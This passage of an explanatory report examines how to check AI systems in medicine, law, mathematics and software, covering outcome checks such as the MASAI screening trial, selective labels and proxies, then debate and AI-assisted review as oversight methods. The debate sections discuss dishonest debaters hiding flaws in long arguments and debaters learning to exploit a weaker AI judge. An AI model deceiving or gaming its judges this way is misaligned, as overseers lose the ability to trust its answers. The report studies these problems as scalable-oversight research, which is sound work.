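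None of these figures covers contracts, court filings or other legal records. Medical research papers are a separate case. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates from changes in word frequencies that by the end of 2025, AI was helping to write 89% of new papers in the PMC archive. But a researcher who uses AI to polish a paragraph may still have made every observation in it.

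An AI scribe may write almost all of a patient's note and still record the diagnosis that the doctor spoke aloud. Used as a training label, that diagnosis is as independent of the AI as the doctor's opinion was. An AI-drafted X-ray report, by contrast, contains the system's own reading of the image. If the radiologist changes nothing, developers cannot tell from the text whether the radiologist agreed with that reading or never formed an opinion.

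## Checking AI against outcomes instead of opinions

A radiologist's signature on an unchanged AI-drafted report is weak evidence that the report is right. But if the report missed a tumour, the tumour's later growth can reveal the error. An *outcome check* tests an answer against a later event or measurement like this instead of an expert's opinion. Professions differ in whether such an event exists, how soon it happens and how many cases it covers.

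### A trial that counted the cancers screening missed

The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. The readers could see the score, and at the end of each reading they could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas.

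The radiologists recalled women with suspicious images or symptoms for further tests, and the researchers counted a cancer only if a pathologist had confirmed it in tissue from a biopsy or an operation. This is better than asking another radiologist, but women with clear mammograms do not have biopsies, so even if a method of reading missed half of all cancers, no biopsy would reveal the error.

*Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one, fill much of this gap. Often the woman has noticed a lump. The cancer counts against the screening round that failed to find it, and nobody has to reread the old mammogram. The women in MASAI did not know which kind of reading they had received, so this could not affect how soon they went to a doctor.

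Researchers have judged screening this way for decades. Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, found few interval cancers among women over 50 in the first two years after a clear mammogram. In the third year, the rate rose to nearly half that of a comparison group not invited to screening. Among women in their forties, it was already nearly 40% of the comparison group's rate in the first year. Two methods of reading mammograms therefore have to be compared over the same period and in women of similar ages, which random assignment ensures.

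Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines them with the earlier detection and workload figures, and with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
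| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported method narrowly met this criterion. The trial is good evidence that the reduction in reading did not let many more cancers through, but it does not establish that fewer got through.

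The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the standard group had only 355. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65. Others are probably cancers that standard reading would have found a round or two later, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

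Some tumours grow from nothing visible to a lump within months, so an interval cancer doesn't prove that somebody misread a mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed eight of the cancers and that another ten had shown small but significant signs. In 19 cases, they saw nothing even in hindsight. So a hospital has to ask radiologists again to find out which interval cancers were errors. MASAI avoided this by comparing two randomly assigned groups, in which unavoidable cancers should be about equally common.

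The trial tested radiologists and AI together, and the radiologists did not simply follow the AI. The researchers had told them to recall the women the AI scored highest, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 39% of these women. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that these radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The trial provides no evidence about radiologists who have always worked with AI, who might be worse at rejecting its false alarms.

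### Training on patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

Developers can also train a model on outcomes. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by the damage visible on an X-ray, but patients with the same grade can feel very different amounts of pain. In the United States, Black patients report more pain on average than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, some people had wondered whether factors outside the knee, such as stress, were making the pain worse.

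In 2021, Jure Leskovec and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain each patient reported. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the standard grades leave out.

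A network trained and tested only on the grades could not have found this. Leskovec's team still relied partly on radiologists, because the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for in X-rays.

Patients' reports of pain also have limits as labels. The network can use anything in the image that tends to accompany pain, such as signs of body weight, even if it doesn't cause the pain. A patient's report is a good label for how much a knee hurts, but it doesn't show whether an operation would help.

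### Waiting for the outcome

The last woman joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the final results came out in January 2026. If a developer updates its system every year, a hospital reading such results will be using a version about three updates newer than the one tested. The results apply to the new version only as far as it resembles the old one, and retraining can make a model worse.

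It takes even longer to confirm that someone is healthy. The Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* needed mammograms that an AI system had rated as high risk in women who did not have cancer. To confirm that the women were cancer-free, it required two further clear screening rounds, which meant following them for up to six years. Britain screens women only every three years, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* allowed up to 39 months for a cancer to appear. Some local databases were also missing interval cancers, so the researchers had to add known cases to match the rates in the national records.

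The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has started recruiting for a trial called EDITH. The trial will be much larger than MASAI. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the last women have their mammograms in late 2029, their interval cancers will keep appearing until late 2032.

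The outcomes are also rare. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women. At that rate, a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would see about 16. If the number rose to 24 the following year, the cause might be a faulty update to the AI, but it could easily be chance. A single hospital may therefore have too few outcomes to notice that its own system has got worse, even if the same measure works well in a national trial.

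### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A system that selects people for a test also determines whose results are recorded. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind encountered it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the company wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. The records showed whether applicants accepted by the officers had repaid, including those the AI would have refused. But applicants refused by the officers never received loans, so the company couldn't check whether the AI would have been right to accept them.

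The same problem can make a better diagnostic system look worse. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients have a certain cancer. A hospital's current system sends 100 patients for a biopsy, which finds 40 cancers. The other 20 patients with cancer go home, and the records list them as healthy. A developer then tests a new system on these records. It also selects 100 patients. Of these, 70 had a biopsy, and 35 of them have cancer. The other 30 never had a biopsy, and 15 of them have cancer.

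| | Current system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers it really detects | 40 of 60 (67%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Cancers it detects according to the records | 40 of 40 (100%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Real false alarms | 60 | 50 |
| False alarms according to the records | 60 | 65 |

The new system detects more cancers with fewer false alarms, but it scores worse on both measures when checked against the records, because this check counts patients without a biopsy as healthy. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies this assumption as one of two ways that biased human decisions typically produce a biased algorithm. The other is training the algorithm to predict the human decision itself.

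The developer could instead leave out everyone who had no biopsy. That removes the false labels, but also the 30 patients on whom the new system's advantage depends. The developer can then conclude only that the new system would have found between 35 and 65 cancers, so it could be better or worse than one that found 40.

Studies that run an AI system on old mammograms face a milder version of this. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which a commercial system reached an AUC of 0.93. The study counted interval cancers as well as those found at screening, so it included many of the cancers that radiologists had missed. But if the AI flagged a slow-growing cancer that nobody had found by the next screening round, the flag would still count as a false alarm. The study also estimated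 that radiologists could skip about 70% of their readings and miss only 2.7% of cancers, but this estimate covered only cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

Courts have a similar difficulty with bail, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Some American courts use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will miss the trial or commit another crime if released. Nobody can observe these outcomes for defendants who stay in jail. Outcomes for released defendants with similar records are an unreliable substitute, because the judge may have jailed someone for a reason not in the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data give only a range for an algorithm's performance. An exact figure requires assuming that the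 recorded facts account for who was released.

A randomised trial that compares people with and without AI advice can show whether the advice reduces errors, even when some outcomes are never observed. D'Amour describes this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose two random groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. Officers working alone approve 600, of whom 60 default. Officers with AI advice approve 650, of whom 50 default. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would default if they got a loan, so the officers with AI must have refused about ten more of them. They also approved 600 people who repaid, compared with 540. AI advice therefore reduced both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals, although nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted.

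This works only if a loan turns out the same way whether or not the AI helped to approve it. It also measures officers who use the AI, not the AI by itself. If the AI alone would have approved applicants whom both groups of officers refused, those applicants' outcomes are unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only upper and lower limits on the AI's performance. A trial can therefore justify giving professionals an AI adviser, but it may not show whether the AI could replace them.

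The direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of 1,315 women who had clear mammograms but whom an AI system had rated as high risk. The researchers chose at random which women received an MRI scan. Over 27 months, they counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. These occurred in 26.1 of every 1,000 women without the scan and 4.8 of every 1,000 with it.

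The scans found cancers in women whom the ordinary process had cleared, so the AI's warnings contained information that the mammogram readings had missed. But the trial did not include scans of women whom the AI had rated as low risk, so it cannot show which cancers the AI misses. To find out, a hospital would have to scan a random sample of those women. The sample would need to be large. In the invented hospital, scanning 90 of the 900 patients who had no biopsy would find only about two of the 20 missing cancers.

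### Treatment that hides the answer

Doctors can prevent an event that a model predicted, or cause it by withholding treatment. Similarly, they treat almost every cancer that screening finds, so nobody learns how it would have developed untreated. Some of these cancers would never have caused symptoms, and detecting one of those is called *overdiagnosis*. The pathologist is right to call it cancer and the AI gets credit for finding it, but the patient has an unnecessary operation.

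Interval cancers do not reveal this kind of error, because a harmless growth would not have become one. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three MASAI analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Hernström and colleagues looked for indirect signs of overdiagnosis. AI-supported reading found 68 *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the standard group. Of the 23 extra cases, 21 were in the milk ducts. Twelve of those were high-grade, the kind likely to become invasive, nine were intermediate, and none were low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless.

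That is reassuring, but the grade is a pathologist's judgement about how a growth is likely to behave, so this evidence still depends on expert opinion. Following both groups for many more years would give a firmer answer. If AI only finds cancers earlier, the standard group should gradually catch up with the 65 additional cancers in the AI group. If it never does, and the gap was not due to chance, some of those cancers were overdiagnosed. Both groups would need the same kind of screening from then on, which will be hard to arrange now that, according to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to use AI.

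### Measuring the wrong thing

Even an outcome that is recorded promptly for everyone may not be the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a decision-maker cares about from the *proxy*, the recorded quantity that stands in for it. For instance, databases record the cost of a patient's care but not the patient's medical need. A very ill patient who cannot get treatment costs little, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still rank that patient among the healthy. The paper cites research in which a poor choice of proxy led to racial disparities in access to care. Re-arrest is a similar proxy for committing another crime, since it depends partly on where the police look.

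Chouldechova and colleagues devised a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. Even a perfect cost model would leave poor patients without help. The test needs no data and can expose a bad proxy before anyone builds the model.

Colonoscopy is a harder case. In a trial of 685 patients that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, with the gain concentrated in growths smaller than 10 mm. Doctors remove adenomas to prevent bowel cancer, but the trial did not measure cancer. A system could score extremely well by finding every tiny adenoma, yet mostly create extra work if few of them would ever have become cancer. The detection rate is still a sensible measure, because missed adenomas leave some patients at risk, but it cannot establish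 how many cancers the AI prevents.

When several proxies exist, developers can train a model on one and test it on the rest, an approach Guerdan and colleagues describe. A child welfare agency might train a model to predict which children will be placed in foster care, then check whether it also predicts which children will be hospitalized for injuries. Officials decide on foster care, perhaps after seeing a risk score, while hospitals record the injuries. If the model predicts both, it is less likely to have learned only the officials' habits. But the proxies may share a flaw, such as closer surveillance of poor families.

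### In law, the outcome is another judgment

A lawyer who wants to know whether an AI system's legal analysis was right might wait for a court to rule. The ruling has consequences whatever the lawyer thinks, but it is also an opinion, which the judge forms by reading arguments. Because the judge has authority, the ruling settles whether that court will enforce a clause, but it is only one expert's answer to whether the clause is sound under the law, and another judge might have given a different one. If judges come to rely on the same AI systems as lawyers, their rulings will no longer be independent of those systems either.

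An appeal adds judges, usually with more time, but they have read the first judgment and often defer to the trial judge on the facts. Appeals also produce selective labels, because people do not appeal at random, and some accept a wrong ruling because they cannot afford to fight it. If a court makes 1,000 rulings, the losing side appeals against 50, and the higher court overturns 15, that is 30% of the appealed rulings and 1.5% of all rulings, but neither figure is the court's error rate.

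Settlements are even weaker evidence. The amount depends on the merits of the claim, but also on legal costs, how badly each side wants to avoid publicity and how long each side can wait. A company may pay to end a claim that has no merit. If settlement figures are not confidential, they can therefore test a model that predicts what the parties will accept, but not one that assesses who is right. Most contracts never lead even to a settlement. A clause that nobody has disputed may be well drafted, or it may have a flaw that no situation has exposed yet.

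Lawyers can check AI more systematically in document review, where they search a large collection for material they have to hand over to the other side. Suppose an AI system sorts a million documents, and 80,000 of the 100,000 it selects are relevant. Lawyers then read a random 2,000 of the 900,000 it rejected and find ten relevant ones. That suggests the system missed about 4,500 in total and found roughly 95% of the relevant documents. Reading a rejected document harms nobody, so lawyers can deal with selective labels in a way that medicine seldom can.

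But the audit still depends on the lawyers' opinion of what is relevant. If they recognise only half of the relevant documents in the sample, the system actually missed about 9,000 and found 90%. The audit is a good source of independent labels if the lawyers do not know how the system sorted each document, but it is not an outcome check. Law does have outcome checks for some narrow questions. Anyone can look up whether a case cited by an AI system exists and whether a quotation from it is accurate, but whether the case supports the argument is a matter of judgement.

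### Proofs and programs

Mathematics is at the other extreme. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

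A computer can check a proof because checking one requires much less than finding one. Lean has a small core program that tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. It applies the same rules to a proof by a student and a proof by an AI system that outperforms every mathematician. How persuasive the proof is doesn't affect the result. Unlike checking medical predictions, checking a proof doesn't involve following patients or dealing with missing cases. The check is therefore as useful for training a system as for testing one, like the rules of Go.

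People still have to agree that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A computer would accept a proof that every even number that is also odd is the sum of two primes, because there are no such numbers. A subtler mistake in a definition could make a famous conjecture just as easy to prove. People also have to check that the proof assumes nothing extra. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, and any number of mathematicians can examine them without following the argument. This leaves little for experts to judge, and they understand it well.

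Software lies between mathematics and medicine because a computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but people usually choose the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, used tests to check AI systems' fixes for real problems in open-source software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

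A test can reject a correct solution if its author had one particular solution in mind. Suppose a program should reject impossible dates, and the original programmer made it display "invalid date". A test that checks for those exact words would fail a program that rejects the same dates with the message "no such day". The benchmark's two faults can also reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original solution would pass this test, while one that solved the problem itself might not.

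The tests contain human errors, just as radiologists' labels do, but errors in the tests are easier to correct. Anyone can run a rejected program again and see which test it failed and why. A developer who suspects that a label in an old radiology dataset is wrong may have no tissue to examine or patient to call back.

### When outcomes can replace expert labels

An outcome is a good substitute for an expert's label only if people look for it in the cases the AI cleared as well as those it flagged. A large random sample of each is enough. Breast cancer nearly meets this condition without any special effort, because most women with a growing lump eventually see a doctor, but badly drafted contracts and rejected loan applications do not.

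If the AI's answer can change the outcome, developers also need a comparison group to measure how much it did. Random assignment provides one, but only while some people still receive care without the AI. The MASAI trial could compare AI-supported reading with standard double reading because Sweden still had enough radiologists to do both. Once a country has stopped double reading, it can compare a new AI system only with an old one. That comparison can show which system is better, but not whether both have become worse than the radiologists they replaced.

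How long developers can wait for outcomes depends on how often the system changes. A three-year delay is tolerable if the system stays the same for ten years, but not if its developer updates it every few months, unless a faster measure reliably predicts the slow one. Developers can test this on old cases where they have both measures. They would have to repeat the test after major changes, because an AI system may improve the fast measure without changing the slow one, for example by finding more tiny adenomas.

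Someone also has to be able to recognise the outcome without relying on the AI. In MASAI, pathologists supplied the ground truth, so the trial replaced radiologists' opinions with those of other experts who had better evidence. This works as long as pathologists judge the tissue themselves. If they adopted an AI system's answers, biopsy results would also be labels influenced by AI. A death or a computer-checked proof needs much less interpretation than a biopsy.

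Many professional tasks meet these conditions only in some cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes a compromise for child welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate and the outcome is known only for those. The method uses the experts' decision as the label in cases where they consistently agree, and the recorded outcome in the rest. In simulations with missing outcomes, it did better than the alternatives except when the experts shared the same bias. Experts who defer to the same AI system share its biases, so a hospital that combined labels in this way would still need some experts who had not seen the AI's answers.

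Outcomes also come too late to settle individual cases. Two years of data on interval cancers can show that a screening programme is missing too many tumours, but a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a mammogram has to decide whether to recall the woman before her outcome is known.

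## Debate and AI-assisted review in professional work

Alignment researchers have proposed using other AI systems to check an AI system's answer before any outcome is known. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who is less able at the task than they are. In AI-assisted review, an AI system looks for errors in a piece of work, and a person decides whether they are real. Both methods try to replace a question the person cannot answer with smaller ones they can.

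### A debate about a contract clause

Suppose a manager with no legal training wants to know whether a 90-page supply contract makes the company liable for a customer's lost profits if a delivery is late. System A answers no, because clause 14 excludes "indirect and consequential loss". System B answers yes. B disputes only the weakest step in A's argument, arguing that profits a customer loses as a direct result of late delivery can count as direct loss, which clause 14 does not exclude. A replies that clause 1 defines consequential loss to include all lost profits. B replies that an amendment signed a year later deleted those words.

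The manager can now open the amendment and see whether the words are gone. Unlike the original question, this requires no legal training. The manager never examines most of the contract, and does not need to if both systems argue as well as they can, because A would have used any better defence than clause 1 and B would have attacked any weaker step it found.

A debate about a scan could go the same way. A claims that a round spot in the lung is a tumour, and B claims that it is a blood vessel seen end-on. A replies that a vessel would continue through the neighbouring images, and this spot does not. A doctor with no training in radiology can check this by looking at those images. But if A and B disagree about whether a faint shadow is there at all, the debate ends with a question that still needs a radiologist to answer.

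### Why a false answer should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate.

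The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A system that defends a false answer has to make every part of its story fit the facts, while its opponent only has to find one part that does not. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go and can count the score at the end, but could not have chosen the moves.

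In principle, debate can settle questions that are too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose debater A says that 4,120 of a company's 1,048,576 emails mention a certain project, and debater B says the number is wrong. A has to state how many there are in each half of the collection. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and B points to it. A then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single email, which the judge can read.

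Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They also prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. With a single debater, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check once found.

The paper's one formal experiment used a small neural network as the judge and involved no people or language. The judge saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge could identify 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Much of this gain came from making the dishonest program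 commit to one wrong digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

The proof also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, whereas people tend to accept weak arguments for things they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges might help. They also worry that a debate follows a single line of argument, while many judgements, such as a diagnosis based on several weak signs, require weighing different kinds of evidence together. Training systems to be convincing could teach them to deceive. Debate relies on the opponent to expose deception, so it fails if the opponent misses it or the judge does not understand the opponent's explanation.

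### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the email example, B has to know which half of the collection A has miscounted. If B does not know, the debate can run into what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called the problem of obfuscated arguments. The dishonest side presents a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but finding its factors may take longer than anyone can wait. Suppose A falsely claims that such a number is prime. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If only one is false, B has a 10% chance of picking it. A then divides the range B picked into ten again. After three rounds, B has one chance in 1,000 of having picked the range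 with a factor every time. The judge sees B repeatedly fail to find a mistake and sides with A.

An experienced lawyer reading a 200-page legal opinion might likewise be sure that its conclusion is wrong but unable to find the sentence where the reasoning fails.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that B no longer has to find the flaw. A, now called the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. B, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. A then chooses one claim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. A gains points if it was right about the direction of B's error and loses points if it was wrong.

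Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. B rates each claim 90% likely to be true. If A picks a claim and says the estimate is too low, A gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so on average A gains nothing. But if A's argument is sound and all ten claims are true, A gains 0.1 every time. An honest prover therefore does better than one that hides a flaw, even though B never finds the flaw.

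This does not work well for every sound argument. Suppose a conclusion fails if any one of 100 steps is false. B can reject it by lowering its estimate of each step by one percentage point, so A gains only 0.01 by showing that a step is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*, which means that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some reasonably small ρ. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100.

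Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast long chains of definitions with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, B would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4. Arguments that pool many pieces of evidence, as scientific and legal arguments often do, are therefore better suited to this method than such chains. If A can find no stable argument, it loses even when its answer is correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer kind of error.

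The result is a mathematical proof that, for ideal debaters, honesty is the better strategy on average. It does not guarantee that the judge is right in every case. B also needs more computing power than A, and the amount grows steeply with the number of claims in each round. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

The theory also cannot establish that the person judging the debate is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition, while a real person may make mistakes when checking. A doctor who has lost the skill to read scans would make such mistakes more often.

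### Early experiments and the hidden text

To test debate, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters. Early experiments usually arranged this by hiding information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue over questions about a text that the judge could see only through the passages the debaters quoted. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

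Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the text can quote the missing passage. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

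Debate helped less when no text was hidden from the judge. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate's gains over consultancy in these tests as smaller, and without hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

Some professional work resembles the hidden-text experiments. A lawyer who cannot read a million documents needs someone to point out the passages that matter. But a doctor who needs help with a scan can see the whole image and lacks the skill to interpret it. The early successes are therefore better evidence for document review than for radiology.

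Comparing debate with consultancy can also overstate the benefit of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it considers correct, which is how people normally use a chatbot. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, debate is more useful than copying its answers only if the judge is then right more than 90% of the time.

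### Human judges on medical and scientific claims

Two later studies tested human judges without hiding a text in this way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them.

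In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used as debate topics ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each judge read one debate.

| Study | Method | Judges' accuracy before | Judges' accuracy after |
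|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the COVID-19 study, consultancy did most of its harm when the adviser was wrong and the judge had been right. In those sessions, judges abandoned their correct answer about half the time. When the adviser was right and the judge had been wrong, judges changed their minds about three-quarters of the time. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to benefit from an adviser who was wrong half the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.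 Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage in final accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement, 16 points, but accuracy started below chance because so many judges had begun with a false belief. The percentages fit 38 of 92 judges being correct before the debate and 53 afterwards. If 92 people guessed, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven. The debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but a hospital could not rely on a judge who is right 58% of the time.

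Combining several judges helped more, as Irving and colleagues had suggested it might. Having the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the total. A firm could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to send to a specialist.

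Both studies assigned the adviser's side at random, so neither shows that debate beats an adviser who gives its honest opinion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) disputes the method more generally.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI system would save time, but the results were mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also report that in earlier research, training debaters with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less of this kind of exploitation with debate than with standard training on an AI system's ratings. In that study, one system proposed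 a solution, another criticised it, and the first replied before the judge decided.

### Non-experts who check an AI's answer

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching, Cotra's test of how well less capable people can supervise a model. They simply had participants chat with a language model before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions required specialist knowledge, and others were about long stories that the participants had too little time to finish. Participants who could use the model did better than the model alone or people without it.

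*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the specialist questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they did not question the model. This suggests that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

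This strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each, and guesses the rest. They get about 55 right. A model gets 70% right on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 82 right. This is better than either would do alone, but the person has caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they could not answer. If the questions become so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the combined score falls to the model's 70%.

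Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5. The people who used it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate, were right 73% of the time. Neither group outperformed the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

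In the main experiment, the team gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each, over several weeks. The freelancers first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

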